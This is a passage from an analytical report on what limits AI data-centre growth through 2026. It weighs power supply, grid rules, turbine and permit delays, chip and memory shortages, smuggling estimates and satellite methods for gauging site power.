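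Flexibility costs little if the site computes less. Losing 0.25% of a year's computing at New Carlisle would waste $17.5 million of the site's $7 billion yearly write-off, or about $16 per kilowatt of capacity. Backup generators would let the site keep computing, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that they cost about $1,000 per kilowatt. The researchers still expect flexibility to spread slowly because of contractual and regulatory obstacles.

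Under Texas rules that took effect in July 2026, a site can connect at its full requested size if it lets ERCOT reduce its demand when nearby lines are overloaded. For example, a 150-megawatt site might have to drop to 100 megawatts until the utility finishes an upgrade. A site with its own new generators can instead accept a permanent limit on what it takes from the grid. These terms are unlikely to have brought much capacity online by the end of 2026, because the Batch Zero results are not due until April 2027.

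Texas has also applied strict conditions to data centres that share a site with an existing power station. By May 2026 it had approved two such arrangements, one of them for a 760-megawatt data centre in Freestone County. Both require the data centre to reduce its demand or switch to backup power when ERCOT asks, and the power station must then return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. Approval does not show how well a data centre full of AI servers will meet these terms in an emergency.

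### Moving to another place, or to several

Some developers look for sites where the grid still has spare capacity. Microsoft says it chose the Atlanta site for its Fairwater data centre because the utility power there is reliable, which let it leave out on-site generators and battery backup for the GPUs. It says the site can achieve 99.99% availability for what 99.9% would cost.

Connecting to the grid used to be the cheapest option, and most American data centres still run on it. A developer could once secure a connection for a gigawatt-scale site with a few million dollars. Holbrook and colleagues say that such cheap connections no longer exist, because a new site of that size now needs new generation as well. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the country's spare generating capacity will run out by 2027, although individual developers may still find locations with some to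 spare. How soon they can get power there depends on how much work the utility has to do on the local lines.

A company can also divide its computing among several smaller sites. This is easiest when the AI is answering users' requests, since each request can go to a different data centre. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that an advisory board to the US Energy Secretary sees this as a way to move demand away from strained grids, though reliable power stations would still be needed.

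Training a single model across distant sites is harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov for a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. They thought developers were likely to build sites of several gigawatts before trying this. Each of the dozen sites would still need a large grid connection, with an average of more than 800 MW, over ten times ERCOT's threshold for a large load.

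### What extra money cannot speed up

A developer can pay more to get a turbine before another buyer, but this doesn't quickly increase the number of turbines made. Pandey and colleagues reported that GE Vernova planned to make 24 GW of gas turbines a year, which would only return it to its output of a decade earlier. Siemens Energy aimed to go from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. Both companies also sell to utilities. The supply of specialized turbine blades also limits production, since four firms make most of the Western supply and also serve the aircraft industry.

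Buyers have started buying and selling places in the queue for turbines. In one case, a buyer took over a delivery slot at 16% above the original price, or 46% including all costs. That can be a good deal for a developer with idle chips, but it doesn't increase the number of turbines. If every developer offers the same premium, the price rises and most still have to wait.

High prices attract new suppliers over time. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for on-site data-centre power in 2025, and 22 a year later. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. This supports Ho and colleagues' view that a shortage of one kind of equipment needn't stop developers who can afford another. But the extra output will arrive over several years, and on-site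 plants also need transformers and switchgear, which are scarce for grid projects too. Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem* reports on an analysis that found on-site gas probably won't be enough to prevent a power shortfall.

Air permits also become harder to get as sites grow. A gas plant that emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a rate that requires good pollution controls, reaches the 250-ton threshold at about 259 megawatts if it runs all year. A gigawatt plant would be far above the threshold. Pandey and colleagues say an air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, one of the faster states.

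Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that OpenAI will use, ran into several of these problems. In November 2025, its developer applied for permits for two separate gas plants, each with planned emissions just under 250 tons. State officials decided that limits so close to the 250-ton threshold weren't enforceable, and the developer lowered them to 245 tons. The state then received about 7,155 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026, the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%.

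The new design still needed gas. A pipeline company had agreed to start deliveries by 15 August 2026, but by then it had no approved route and had laid no pipe. It moved the start date to 1 February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028.

The fuel cells didn't end the permit dispute either. On 23 August 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the air-permit proceedings, and nine days later it unanimously refused the developer's request to lift the pause.

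## Is power the tightest limit on AI data-centre growth?

Power was probably the tightest limit on AI data-centre growth in 2024 and 2025. During 2026, chips became at least as scarce, and the evidence now somewhat favours chips as the tighter limit worldwide. Data-centre space with power is also nearly all taken, so a modest change in the supply of either chips or power could make power the tightest limit again.

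### What each kind of shortage would look like

An input is the binding constraint if its shortage limits growth, so that more of any other input would add nothing. Suppose vendors deliver enough chips in a year to fill 12 GW of data centres. If only 10 GW of powered space opens, power is the binding constraint, and chips for 2 GW go into storage. If 14 GW opens, chips are the binding constraint, and 2 GW of powered space stays empty.

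| Sign | If power is scarcer | If chips are scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalled chips | Pile up beyond the normal installation time | Few beyond that time |
| Powered halls | Fill at once, at rising rents | Wait for hardware |
| Old chips | Owners retire them early to free power | Owners keep them running |
| New chip orders | Buyers postpone them | Manufacturers turn them away |

This list leaves out the price of renting a running chip, although people often cite it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that an H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier. It also cites an index of rental prices for the newer B200, which rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to over $5.04 in mid-March. But the rent covers a building, cooling and electricity as well as the chip, and it goes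 up when any of them is scarce. Rising rents are therefore equally consistent with a shortage of chips and a shortage of power.

Old chips are better evidence. If owners switched off working H100s to make room for new chips, that would suggest they were short of power, but keeping the H100s running wouldn't show that power was plentiful. One megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a GB200 rents for $5.04 (the B200's price), and every chip is always rented, the H100s bring in about $15 million a year and the GB200s about $21 million. An owner with a spare megawatt can add the GB200s and gain the full $21 million. An owner with no spare power has to switch off the H100s first, and gains only $6 million a year from new chips that cost about $18 million.

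At those prices, an owner who is short of power might still keep the H100s for a few years. Large-scale early retirements would therefore be strong evidence of a power shortage, but their absence is only weak evidence against one.

### Who has named power, and who has named chips

In 2024, Epoch AI studied how far AI training could grow by 2030 and expected power to run short before chips. By December 2025, Ho and his colleagues at Epoch were arguing that developers could solve most power problems by spending more money.

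The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, made the strongest case that power is the tightest limit in March 2025. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market, faced waits of up to seven years for power. CSIS also cited xAI's costly rented generators in Memphis as a sign that developers cared more about speed than price.

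CSIS traces the problem to the kind of power stations the country has built. The country's total rated capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW. But planners count only the capacity they can rely on when demand peaks. The grid operator PJM counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity and 13% of a solar farm's, so replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS estimates that the country's dependable capacity has stayed flat since 2010, or possibly fallen.

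CSIS called access to advanced chips a secondary concern because the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. It didn't say how many chips were affected. Some of the hardware that sat idle in early 2025 was also waiting for repairs to overheating racks. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, also from CSIS, describes electricity as by far the most pressing need.

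A year later, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of SemiAnalysis reached a different conclusion in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. They wrote that packaging and data-centre power had held the industry back in earlier years, but that the industry was now "firmly in the silicon shortage phase" because memory and TSMC's most advanced wafers were in short supply.

CNAS agreed in May 2026. It wrote that power had been the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but expected chip production to be the tightest limit for at least the next year. It cited TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, who said in January that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". It also cited Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who said in March that the bottleneck was memory and had previously been power.

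Goldman Sachs again ranked power as the tightest limit in October. Mills (2026), in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, quotes Jason Tofsky, who runs the bank's digital infrastructure business: "Power is probably the forever bottleneck." Goldman expects global power demand from data centres to rise by 170% between 2025 and 2030, with more than 60% of the growth in the United States.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. CSIS described early 2025, SemiAnalysis and CNAS described 2026 and the year or two after it, and Goldman looked towards 2030. The scarcer input could be chips in 2026 and power in 2029.

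Most of these organisations also have something to gain from their answers. Goldman arranges finance for data centres and power projects, and runs funds that invest in them. Tofsky had already made a similar case to investors in May in *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future* (Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy, 2026), which listed power, grid construction and cooling among the chokepoints for AI. SemiAnalysis sells data on chips, memory, data centres and energy, so it has customers on both sides of the question.

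CNAS argued that the United States should restrict chip sales to China because each exported chip is one fewer for American companies. That argument depends on chips being the tightest limit, because if American companies lacked the power to run more chips, selling some abroad would barely reduce the computing they could do. CSIS argued for faster permits and new energy policies, which matter most if power is the tightest limit.

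SemiAnalysis and CNAS aren't fully independent sources on chips, since CNAS takes much of its data from SemiAnalysis. CSIS also relied on SemiAnalysis for its forecasts of data-centre growth. CNAS's lead author previously worked at Epoch AI.

### Chip supply through December 2026

The wafers in shortest supply come from TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. Chips for phones and laptops used most of this capacity until 2026, when nearly all the main AI chips moved to these lines at once. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of the output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. According to CNAS, the lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have been near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance.

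TSMC can't expand production quickly because a new factory takes two to four years to build. It also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, as did the main memory manufacturers, which were losing money at the time. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. An AI company can outbid phone makers for memory, but each bit of high-bandwidth memory it gains removes about three bits of ordinary memory from the supply.

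Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could instead make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. Those chips would need about 3.5 GW, more than three times the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. This assumes Nvidia's planned 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips and the usual allowances for other IT equipment and the building. Making the chips would also require spare packaging capacity at TSMC and more high-bandwidth memory.

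The shortage continued in the second half of 2026. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and other chip designers still couldn't get enough advanced wafers or packaging. In early December, Wei told customers and suppliers that TSMC had no extra wafers. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Wei blamed the companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment, several of whose chief executives were in the room. In March, Chiam and colleagues had identified factory floor space as the obstacle, so the bottleneck may have moved further up the supply chain.

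EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that optical components, circuit boards and advanced packaging, as well as wafers, were constraining Broadcom that month. Chiam and colleagues had described packaging as "tight but easing" in March, but it was evidently still a problem nine months later.

Nvidia's sales kept growing during the chip shortage, but buyers wanted more chips than manufacturers could make. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and that Google couldn't secure enough to meet its 2026 production targets. Analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 output from 4 million chips to 3 million.

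But some of the unmet demand may not be real. During the chip shortage after the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers built too much capacity as a result. In November 2025, Wei said demand for TSMC's advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce. Duplicate orders could inflate that ratio, just as duplicate requests inflate Texas's queue for grid connections. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

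Meta has provided one of the few pieces of evidence about old hardware. CNAS reports that Meta is keeping some of its older data centres in use for longer than planned because, Meta says, it can't buy new servers fast enough to meet demand. A chip shortage would have the same effect. But Meta was referring to servers in general and a shortage of ordinary memory, so its statement may be weak evidence about its AI chips.

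### Powered space is scarce too

Data-centre space for rent almost ran out in the first half of 2026. The property firm CBRE found that only 1.4% of capacity was available to lease, even though the amount under construction had risen by 25% (Sharma, 2026). CBRE's main markets had a total capacity of 10.9 GW (Vincent, 2026), so about 150 MW was vacant, enough for about 72,000 GB200 chips. If chips were much scarcer than power, developers should have had trouble letting new data centres.

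Patrizio (2026) reported in August that the North American data centre market was almost full, with vacancy at just 1%. In November, Cawley (2026) reported that AI companies were taking new space as soon as developers finished it and that vacancy was falling worldwide.

This is the best evidence that power was still a serious constraint in late 2026, and it agrees with Microsoft's complaint in October that third-party capacity had arrived late. But vacancy figures count only unleased space, so a leased hall counts as occupied even if its tenant won't have chips to put in it for months. The figures also leave out the data centres the largest companies build for themselves.

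Low data-centre vacancy is evidence against a large chip shortage. A company that expected to wait a year for chips would have little reason to pay for empty space, unless it feared the space would be gone when the chips arrived. The simplest explanation is that chips and powered space were both scarce, and buyers were reserving whatever they could get of each.

### Why projects run late

Goldman Sachs counted 86 data-centre projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026. It linked 76 of them, or 88%, directly to local opposition. That leaves ten for all other causes, including late grid connections, missing equipment and lack of money.

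Power could still have contributed to many of the delays, because opposition to data centres is often partly about power. Latitude Media (2026) describes a proposed $1 billion data centre in Michigan whose developers withdrew their application after months of protest over water use, transparency and the strain on the electricity grid. Residents may also object to a gas plant that a developer added because the grid connection would take too long. The count also doesn't weight projects by size, so a small proposal that a county rejected counts as much as a gigawatt campus.

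Opposition also tends to stop projects early, before a developer has ordered equipment. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that opponents often defeat speculative plans but rarely stop funded projects that are under way. If so, most of Goldman's 76 projects wouldn't have opened in 2026 anyway, and their cancellation left few chips without a data centre to run in. The cancellations will matter more for capacity later in the decade.

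At sites already under construction, delays usually have several causes. A developer in New Jersey promised the cloud company Nebius 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took much longer than putting up the building. By mid-December, only about 25 megawatts was ready. Even so, Knuhtsen and colleagues note that the first 50 megawatts took under a year, which is fast for the industry.

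Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, including some at a site in Denton, Texas. It reported problems with permits, design changes for Nvidia's GB200 racks, bad weather and construction. Redesigning the building for the new chips delayed its completion, which in turn delayed their installation. Someone who saw only a late site and uninstalled hardware might have blamed a shortage of power.

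Electrical equipment also remains a common cause of delay. In June 2026, suppliers were quoting delivery times of three to five years for one part of large transformers, and several big manufacturers had already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines. Large cloud companies avoid much of this delay by ordering before they have settled a site's design. A smaller developer that waits until it has a tenant and a permit can't order that early.

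### Was half of the capacity planned for 2026 late?

In spring 2026, many news outlets reported that up to half of the American data-centre capacity planned for that year would be late or cancelled. The claim came from Sightline Climate, a company that sells data on energy projects, and it changed as it spread.

Sightline Climate (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the global data-centre capacity due in 2026 could face delays, a finding Axios reported on 24 February in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). About 140 projects totalling at least 16 GW were due to open that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Developers had only announced the other 11 GW, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

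Bloomberg then published an article on 1 April about America's dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) summarised it as saying that nearly half of the projects planned for the year would be delayed or cancelled. TechSpot (2026) applied Sightline's 30% to 50%, and the global count of 140 projects and 16 GW, to the United States alone. The coverage had turned an estimate of worldwide delays into one of US delays and cancellations, although Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations in total by late February.

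The original estimate that 30% to 50% of the 16 GW would be late also seems too low. If only 5 GW was under construction in February and building takes at least a year, the other 11 GW, or about 69%, should have been late. Sightline must have expected some of that to open on time, perhaps because its information about construction was incomplete.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline's data were very incomplete. Using satellite images, they found that two cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Sightline reportedly expected about 12 GW to open in the country in 2026. They say Sightline's list is weighted towards large, publicly announced projects, many of them from inexperienced developers who set unrealistic dates. Sightline's own analyst told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies.

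Another reason Sightline's sample is likely to exaggerate delays is that it covers only projects announced since January 2024. A data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of land to completion, so the sample omits many of the slower, better-prepared projects that were due to open in 2026.

SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has a reason to discredit this one. Its main evidence is that it barely changed its own forecast for the end of 2026 over six months. The change was about 1% for data centres that the largest North American cloud companies build for themselves, and less than 5% for leased ones. But a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. In June, for instance, SemiAnalysis expected Oracle's New Mexico campus to get its first power in 2029, but three months later Holbrook and colleagues at the firm expected the first gas there in spring 2027.

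SemiAnalysis still has the better argument about method, because half of a list of ambitious announcements can be late without half of the country's new capacity being late. But its rebuttal shows only that developers were delivering about as much capacity as SemiAnalysis had expected, which could still be well short of what AI companies wanted.

Munis (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported a different sign of a slowdown, in new proposals rather than openings. Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. That one quarter's additions still exceeded the 16 GW that Sightline expected to open worldwide in all of 2026.

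### Could money run out first?

If finance were the tightest limit, some projects with land, power and access to chips would fail because nobody would lend to them. This may have happened at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. According to Sightline Climate (2026), OpenAI and Oracle spent months discussing an expansion from 1.2 to 2 GW, but dropped it after disputes over financing and repeated changes to OpenAI's forecasts of its needs. The developer, Crusoe, lost its tenant, but Meta was immediately interested in the space.

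The financing dispute may therefore have affected who would use the site more than whether anyone would. In the chip market too, finance was limiting some companies but not yet the industry as a whole. If the whole industry had been short of money, chipmakers would have had unsold products, but TSMC was still turning customers away in December 2026.

That could change, because borrowing is growing quickly. Goldman expects the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026, and expects debt to pay for about 35% of their capital spending. If all the new debt went into capital spending, that spending would total $1.2 trillion, and the companies would have to find the other $780 billion mainly from their own cash. Those companies account for only 40% of the credit that AI businesses are raising, and the rest goes to borrowers that generally have less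 cash.

Smaller companies already feel the effect when they buy equipment. Suppliers of on-site power systems often ask for a deposit of 10% to 15% of the price to hold a place in the queue. A developer that can't raise the deposit may see the problem as a shortage of power, even though a richer competitor could get the same equipment.

### China has power but few advanced chips

China comes close to a natural experiment on whether power is the tightest limit. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, from the industry body IDCA, estimates that data centres use 8.5 GW in China, or 0.8% of the country's electricity, compared with 29.2 GW and 6% in the United States. IDCA compiles such figures from public reports and private contacts, so they are rough. But if data centres took the same share of electricity in China as in the United States, they would use about 64 GW there, nearly as much as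 the 67.7 GW IDCA counts worldwide.

China also adds generating capacity much faster than its data centres could use it. It added 430 GW in 2024, which would supply 86 GW on average even if it produced only a fifth of its rated output. The H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers, would need less than 2% of that.

Chinese companies lack advanced chips because American export rules limit what they can buy and domestic manufacturers can't make enough. CNAS describes the shortage as severe. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from that chip to Vera Rubin, which American companies had already ordered. Electricity supply in China did not affect that decision. The move shows that TSMC's capacity was scarce, since Nvidia could make more of one chip only by making less of another.

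The United States, by contrast, had slow grid connections but held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Access to chips seems to have affected where companies could build more than plentiful electricity did. But American companies could buy chips that Chinese companies couldn't, so this comparison doesn't show whether chips or power limited further data-centre construction in the United States.

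### The limit changes with the company, the place and the quarter

Even when the industry has enough powered space in total to match its supply of chips, some of both can be idle. Suppose two companies have the following amounts, with chips measured by the power they need.

| | Chips | Powered space | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3 GW | 5 GW | 3 GW |
| Company B | 4 GW | 2 GW | 2 GW |
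| Both together | 7 GW | 7 GW | 5 GW |

Company A is short of chips, and Company B is short of power. If Company A rented 2 GW of its space to Company B, all the chips could run. This is one reason AI companies lease so much capacity from each other, though contracts, security requirements and competition can prevent such deals.

Companies have described different limits. In late 2025, Microsoft executives' remarks about empty shells suggested that power was the company's main concern. By early 2026, OpenAI's executives were saying that their constraint had moved from power to chips. CNAS concludes that a company's tightest limit depends on the contracts and assets it already has. A company that secured sites early will run short of chips first, while one with a large chip allocation may run short of sites.

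Location matters for the same reason. SemiAnalysis reports that a grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Developers have responded by building elsewhere, and in the first half of 2026 Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in capacity under construction. In the markets CBRE covers, local approval is now a common obstacle, as is power. Gulf states are using their energy and capital to attract developers. Europe has fallen behind. Carnegie finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

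Whether power is the tightest limit worldwide depends partly on these foreign sites. CNAS notes that American companies own many of the data centres built abroad, and that executives who call chips the tightest constraint are already counting that space. If the US government stopped chip exports to allied countries, those chips would have to go into American data centres, and powered space could again become the tightest constraint.

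The constraint has also changed. Packaging held back chip production in 2023, power was the more common complaint in 2024 and 2025, and the main shortages in early 2026 were of wafers and memory. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth".

A shortage of either power or chips can reduce investment in the other. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers see less demand and build fewer factories. When the power arrives two or three years later, there may not be enough chips to use it. Likewise, developers who can't get chips have reason to postpone new sites, which can leave too little powered space when new chip factories open.

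## What can shipment data not show, and do counts of data centres fill the gap?

Sales figures count chips delivered to customers. They don't show whether a chip is still waiting at a server maker, has crossed a border, is running or has broken. Counting waiting or broken chips as running makes an estimate of running compute too high. Missing a chip's move after delivery can leave the world total right but assign the chip to the wrong country or company.

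### What happens to chips after the sale

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who ends up with its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own around 60% of the world's Nvidia computing capacity. SpaceX and CoreWeave own part of the rest, which leaves roughly a quarter, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of who owns it. Many of these owners are probably smaller cloud companies, some outside the United States. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls sovereign AI, meaning projects to build up computing in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. An analyst who assumed that most chips go to American sites could therefore overstate the strain on American grids, even if their world total was right.

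The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing. Google said that about half of its AI computing in 2025 went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as Google's own AI models. Adding owners' chips to users' chips would therefore count many chips twice. For example, the chips at Colossus 1 would be counted for both SpaceX, which owns the site, and Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it.

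Smuggled chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Documented allegations add up to nearly 300,000. To allow for undetected cases, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the chips diverted from legal channels, which gave an estimate of 530,000. A separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and the volume each one handled, was 700,000. Both estimates have wide ranges.

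Most smuggled chips are probably in use, so they belong in the world total. But someone inspecting the original buyer's data centres wouldn't find them and might assume they were in storage. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 could have been in transit, in a warehouse or in China. Import records alone can't distinguish these cases, but they can suggest a smuggling route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 analysis that found trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia.

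Chips still at server makers inflate estimates of running compute, because Nvidia has already booked them as sold. If every chip spent six weeks there and the capacity sold grew 2.5-fold a year, about 10% of the computing capacity ever sold would be at server makers. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't allow for this time, so they may count chips as a cloud company's while they are still on an assembly line.

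Sales figures also can't show how heavily chips are used, which affects electricity use but not installed compute. Large AI sites typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses between 526 and 701 gigawatt-hours a year. One site can therefore use a third more electricity than another with identical chips.

### Old chips can make way for new ones

Cumulative sales include chips that have failed or that their owners have switched off. For simplicity, the total calculated by You and colleagues does not subtract retired chips, although they put a chip's typical life at three to six years. It would therefore overstate the number of chips in service even if every buyer had plenty of power.

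Retiring old chips also frees electricity for new ones. If the owner of a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, all used by H100s, replaces them with GB200s, the same power provides 76% more computing. The owner has bought 100 megawatts of new hardware, and all of it has power without any new supply from the utility. An analyst who compared chip sales with new data-centre capacity would wrongly conclude that 100 megawatts of hardware was in storage.

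The calculation needs another term, with everything measured in units of power:

growth in unused chips = chips sold − new powered capacity − capacity freed by retirement

Suppose that in one year vendors sell chips that need 12 GW, developers open 9 GW of new capacity, and retired chips free 1 GW. The stock of unused chips then grows by 2 GW, not 3 GW.

Freed power isn't always easy to use. The owner may have to rebuild an old hall before it can take newer racks. The owner may also sell the old chips to someone who runs them elsewhere. The first site then has room for new hardware, but the old chips need power at another site, so no power is freed overall.

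How much room retirements make depends on how fast the industry is growing. If the power needed by each year's new chips grows by a factor *G* annually, and every chip runs for *T* years, the chips retiring now are those that vendors sold *T* years ago, when sales were smaller by a factor of *G^T*. Retirements therefore free enough power for this share of current sales:

share of new chips that can use freed power = *G*^(−*T*)

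| Yearly growth in sales | Chips last 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.5-fold | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| 1.2-fold | 58% | 48% | 33% |

At 2.5-fold growth, replacing old chips barely matters, because the old fleet is very small compared with the new one. If growth slowed to 20% a year, between a third and 58% of new chips could go into space freed by old ones. Chip sales could then far exceed new power capacity for years without a stockpile building up.

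Growth hasn't been that steady, so the result needs checking against actual production. By de Vries-Gao's figures, all the hardware made in 2023 draws about a fifth as much power as all the hardware made in 2025. Retiring everything from 2023 would therefore have freed enough power for about a fifth of the 2025 hardware. The real share was probably much smaller, because owners were still making money from H100s.

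In Epoch AI's model of CoreWeave, retiring old GPUs made room for slightly more new chips than the added power alone could support. CoreWeave's capacity grew by 60 megawatts in 2023, from 10 to 70. The model assumes that the company also retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs, which freed 5 megawatts, so it could install 65 megawatts of H100s. For 2026, the model assumes no retirements because demand for older chips remains strong. Replacement is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between chip sales and new power in 2025 or 2026, though it could explain one later.

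### Estimating a data centre's power from above

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by starting with the data centres themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) announced a public database of large AI sites, which Epoch builds from satellite images, permits and company statements.

Some sites are easy to find because companies announce them, but others have to be searched for. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for cleared land, then recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation.

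Free, low-resolution images are good enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. In sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, researchers can count the fans on a cooling unit. The cooling system has to remove the servers' heat, so its size indicates how much power they can draw. The researchers calculate it as follows:

1. They estimate the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The formula comes from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
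2. They multiply by the number of units, then divide by a factor for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is IT power.
3. They multiply IT power by a peak PUE to get facility power. They normally use 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies about 212 megawatts of cooling. Since cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts.

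A building's size can expose a mistake in the model's estimate, although it isn't an input to the model. The model first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Permits and company statements provide other estimates of a data centre's power. An air permit lists the number and capacity of a site's backup generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install fewer generators than that would require. At Stargate Abilene, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

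Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. The researchers had used the same data to adjust the model, so this is a generous test. For a single site, they expect the estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140 megawatts.

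A more basic limit is that cooling units show how much hardware a building can support, not how much is inside, so the method is poorly suited to finding idle chips. A finished hall with no servers can look much like a full one, and a warehouse full of chips looks like any other warehouse. Drone videos and thermal images can show whether a site is running, but Epoch AI has them only for some sites.

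### Why the other 56% is not a stockpile

Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, according to *AI data centers*. By late November, it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46% on 3 December. The 13 additional sites had raised coverage by only two percentage points, presumably because companies kept installing chips at sites outside the database.

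Much of the other 56% is in data centres that the database leaves out. It covers few sites that opened before 2024, so it misses many older chips that are still running. Coverage is best in the United States. Small sites get less attention but could together hold a lot of hardware. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) counted more than 23 GW under construction at 831 sites in September 2025, an average of about 28 megawatts each, although that includes data centres of every kind. The database can also miss Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

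The coverage figure also depends on chip sales data, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. Epoch AI divides the compute at known sites by an estimate of all running compute, which it derives from chip sales. A rough reconstruction shows how much the assumed lag between sale and deployment matters. If all 99 sites matched the five largest, which average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, they would have about 17 million H100-equivalents. Vendors had sold 20 million by the end of 2025, and if that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it reached about 46 million by the end of November 2026.

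| Assumed wait after sale | Running worldwide | Share at the 99 sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 million | 37% |
| 3 months | 37 million | 46% |
| 6 months | 29 million | 59% |

With a three-month wait, the result matches Epoch AI's estimate. A longer wait raises coverage, because more chips are in storage and fewer are running at sites the database has missed, so low coverage isn't evidence of a stockpile. Epoch AI's 90% interval for coverage, 30% to 79%, also includes all three rows.

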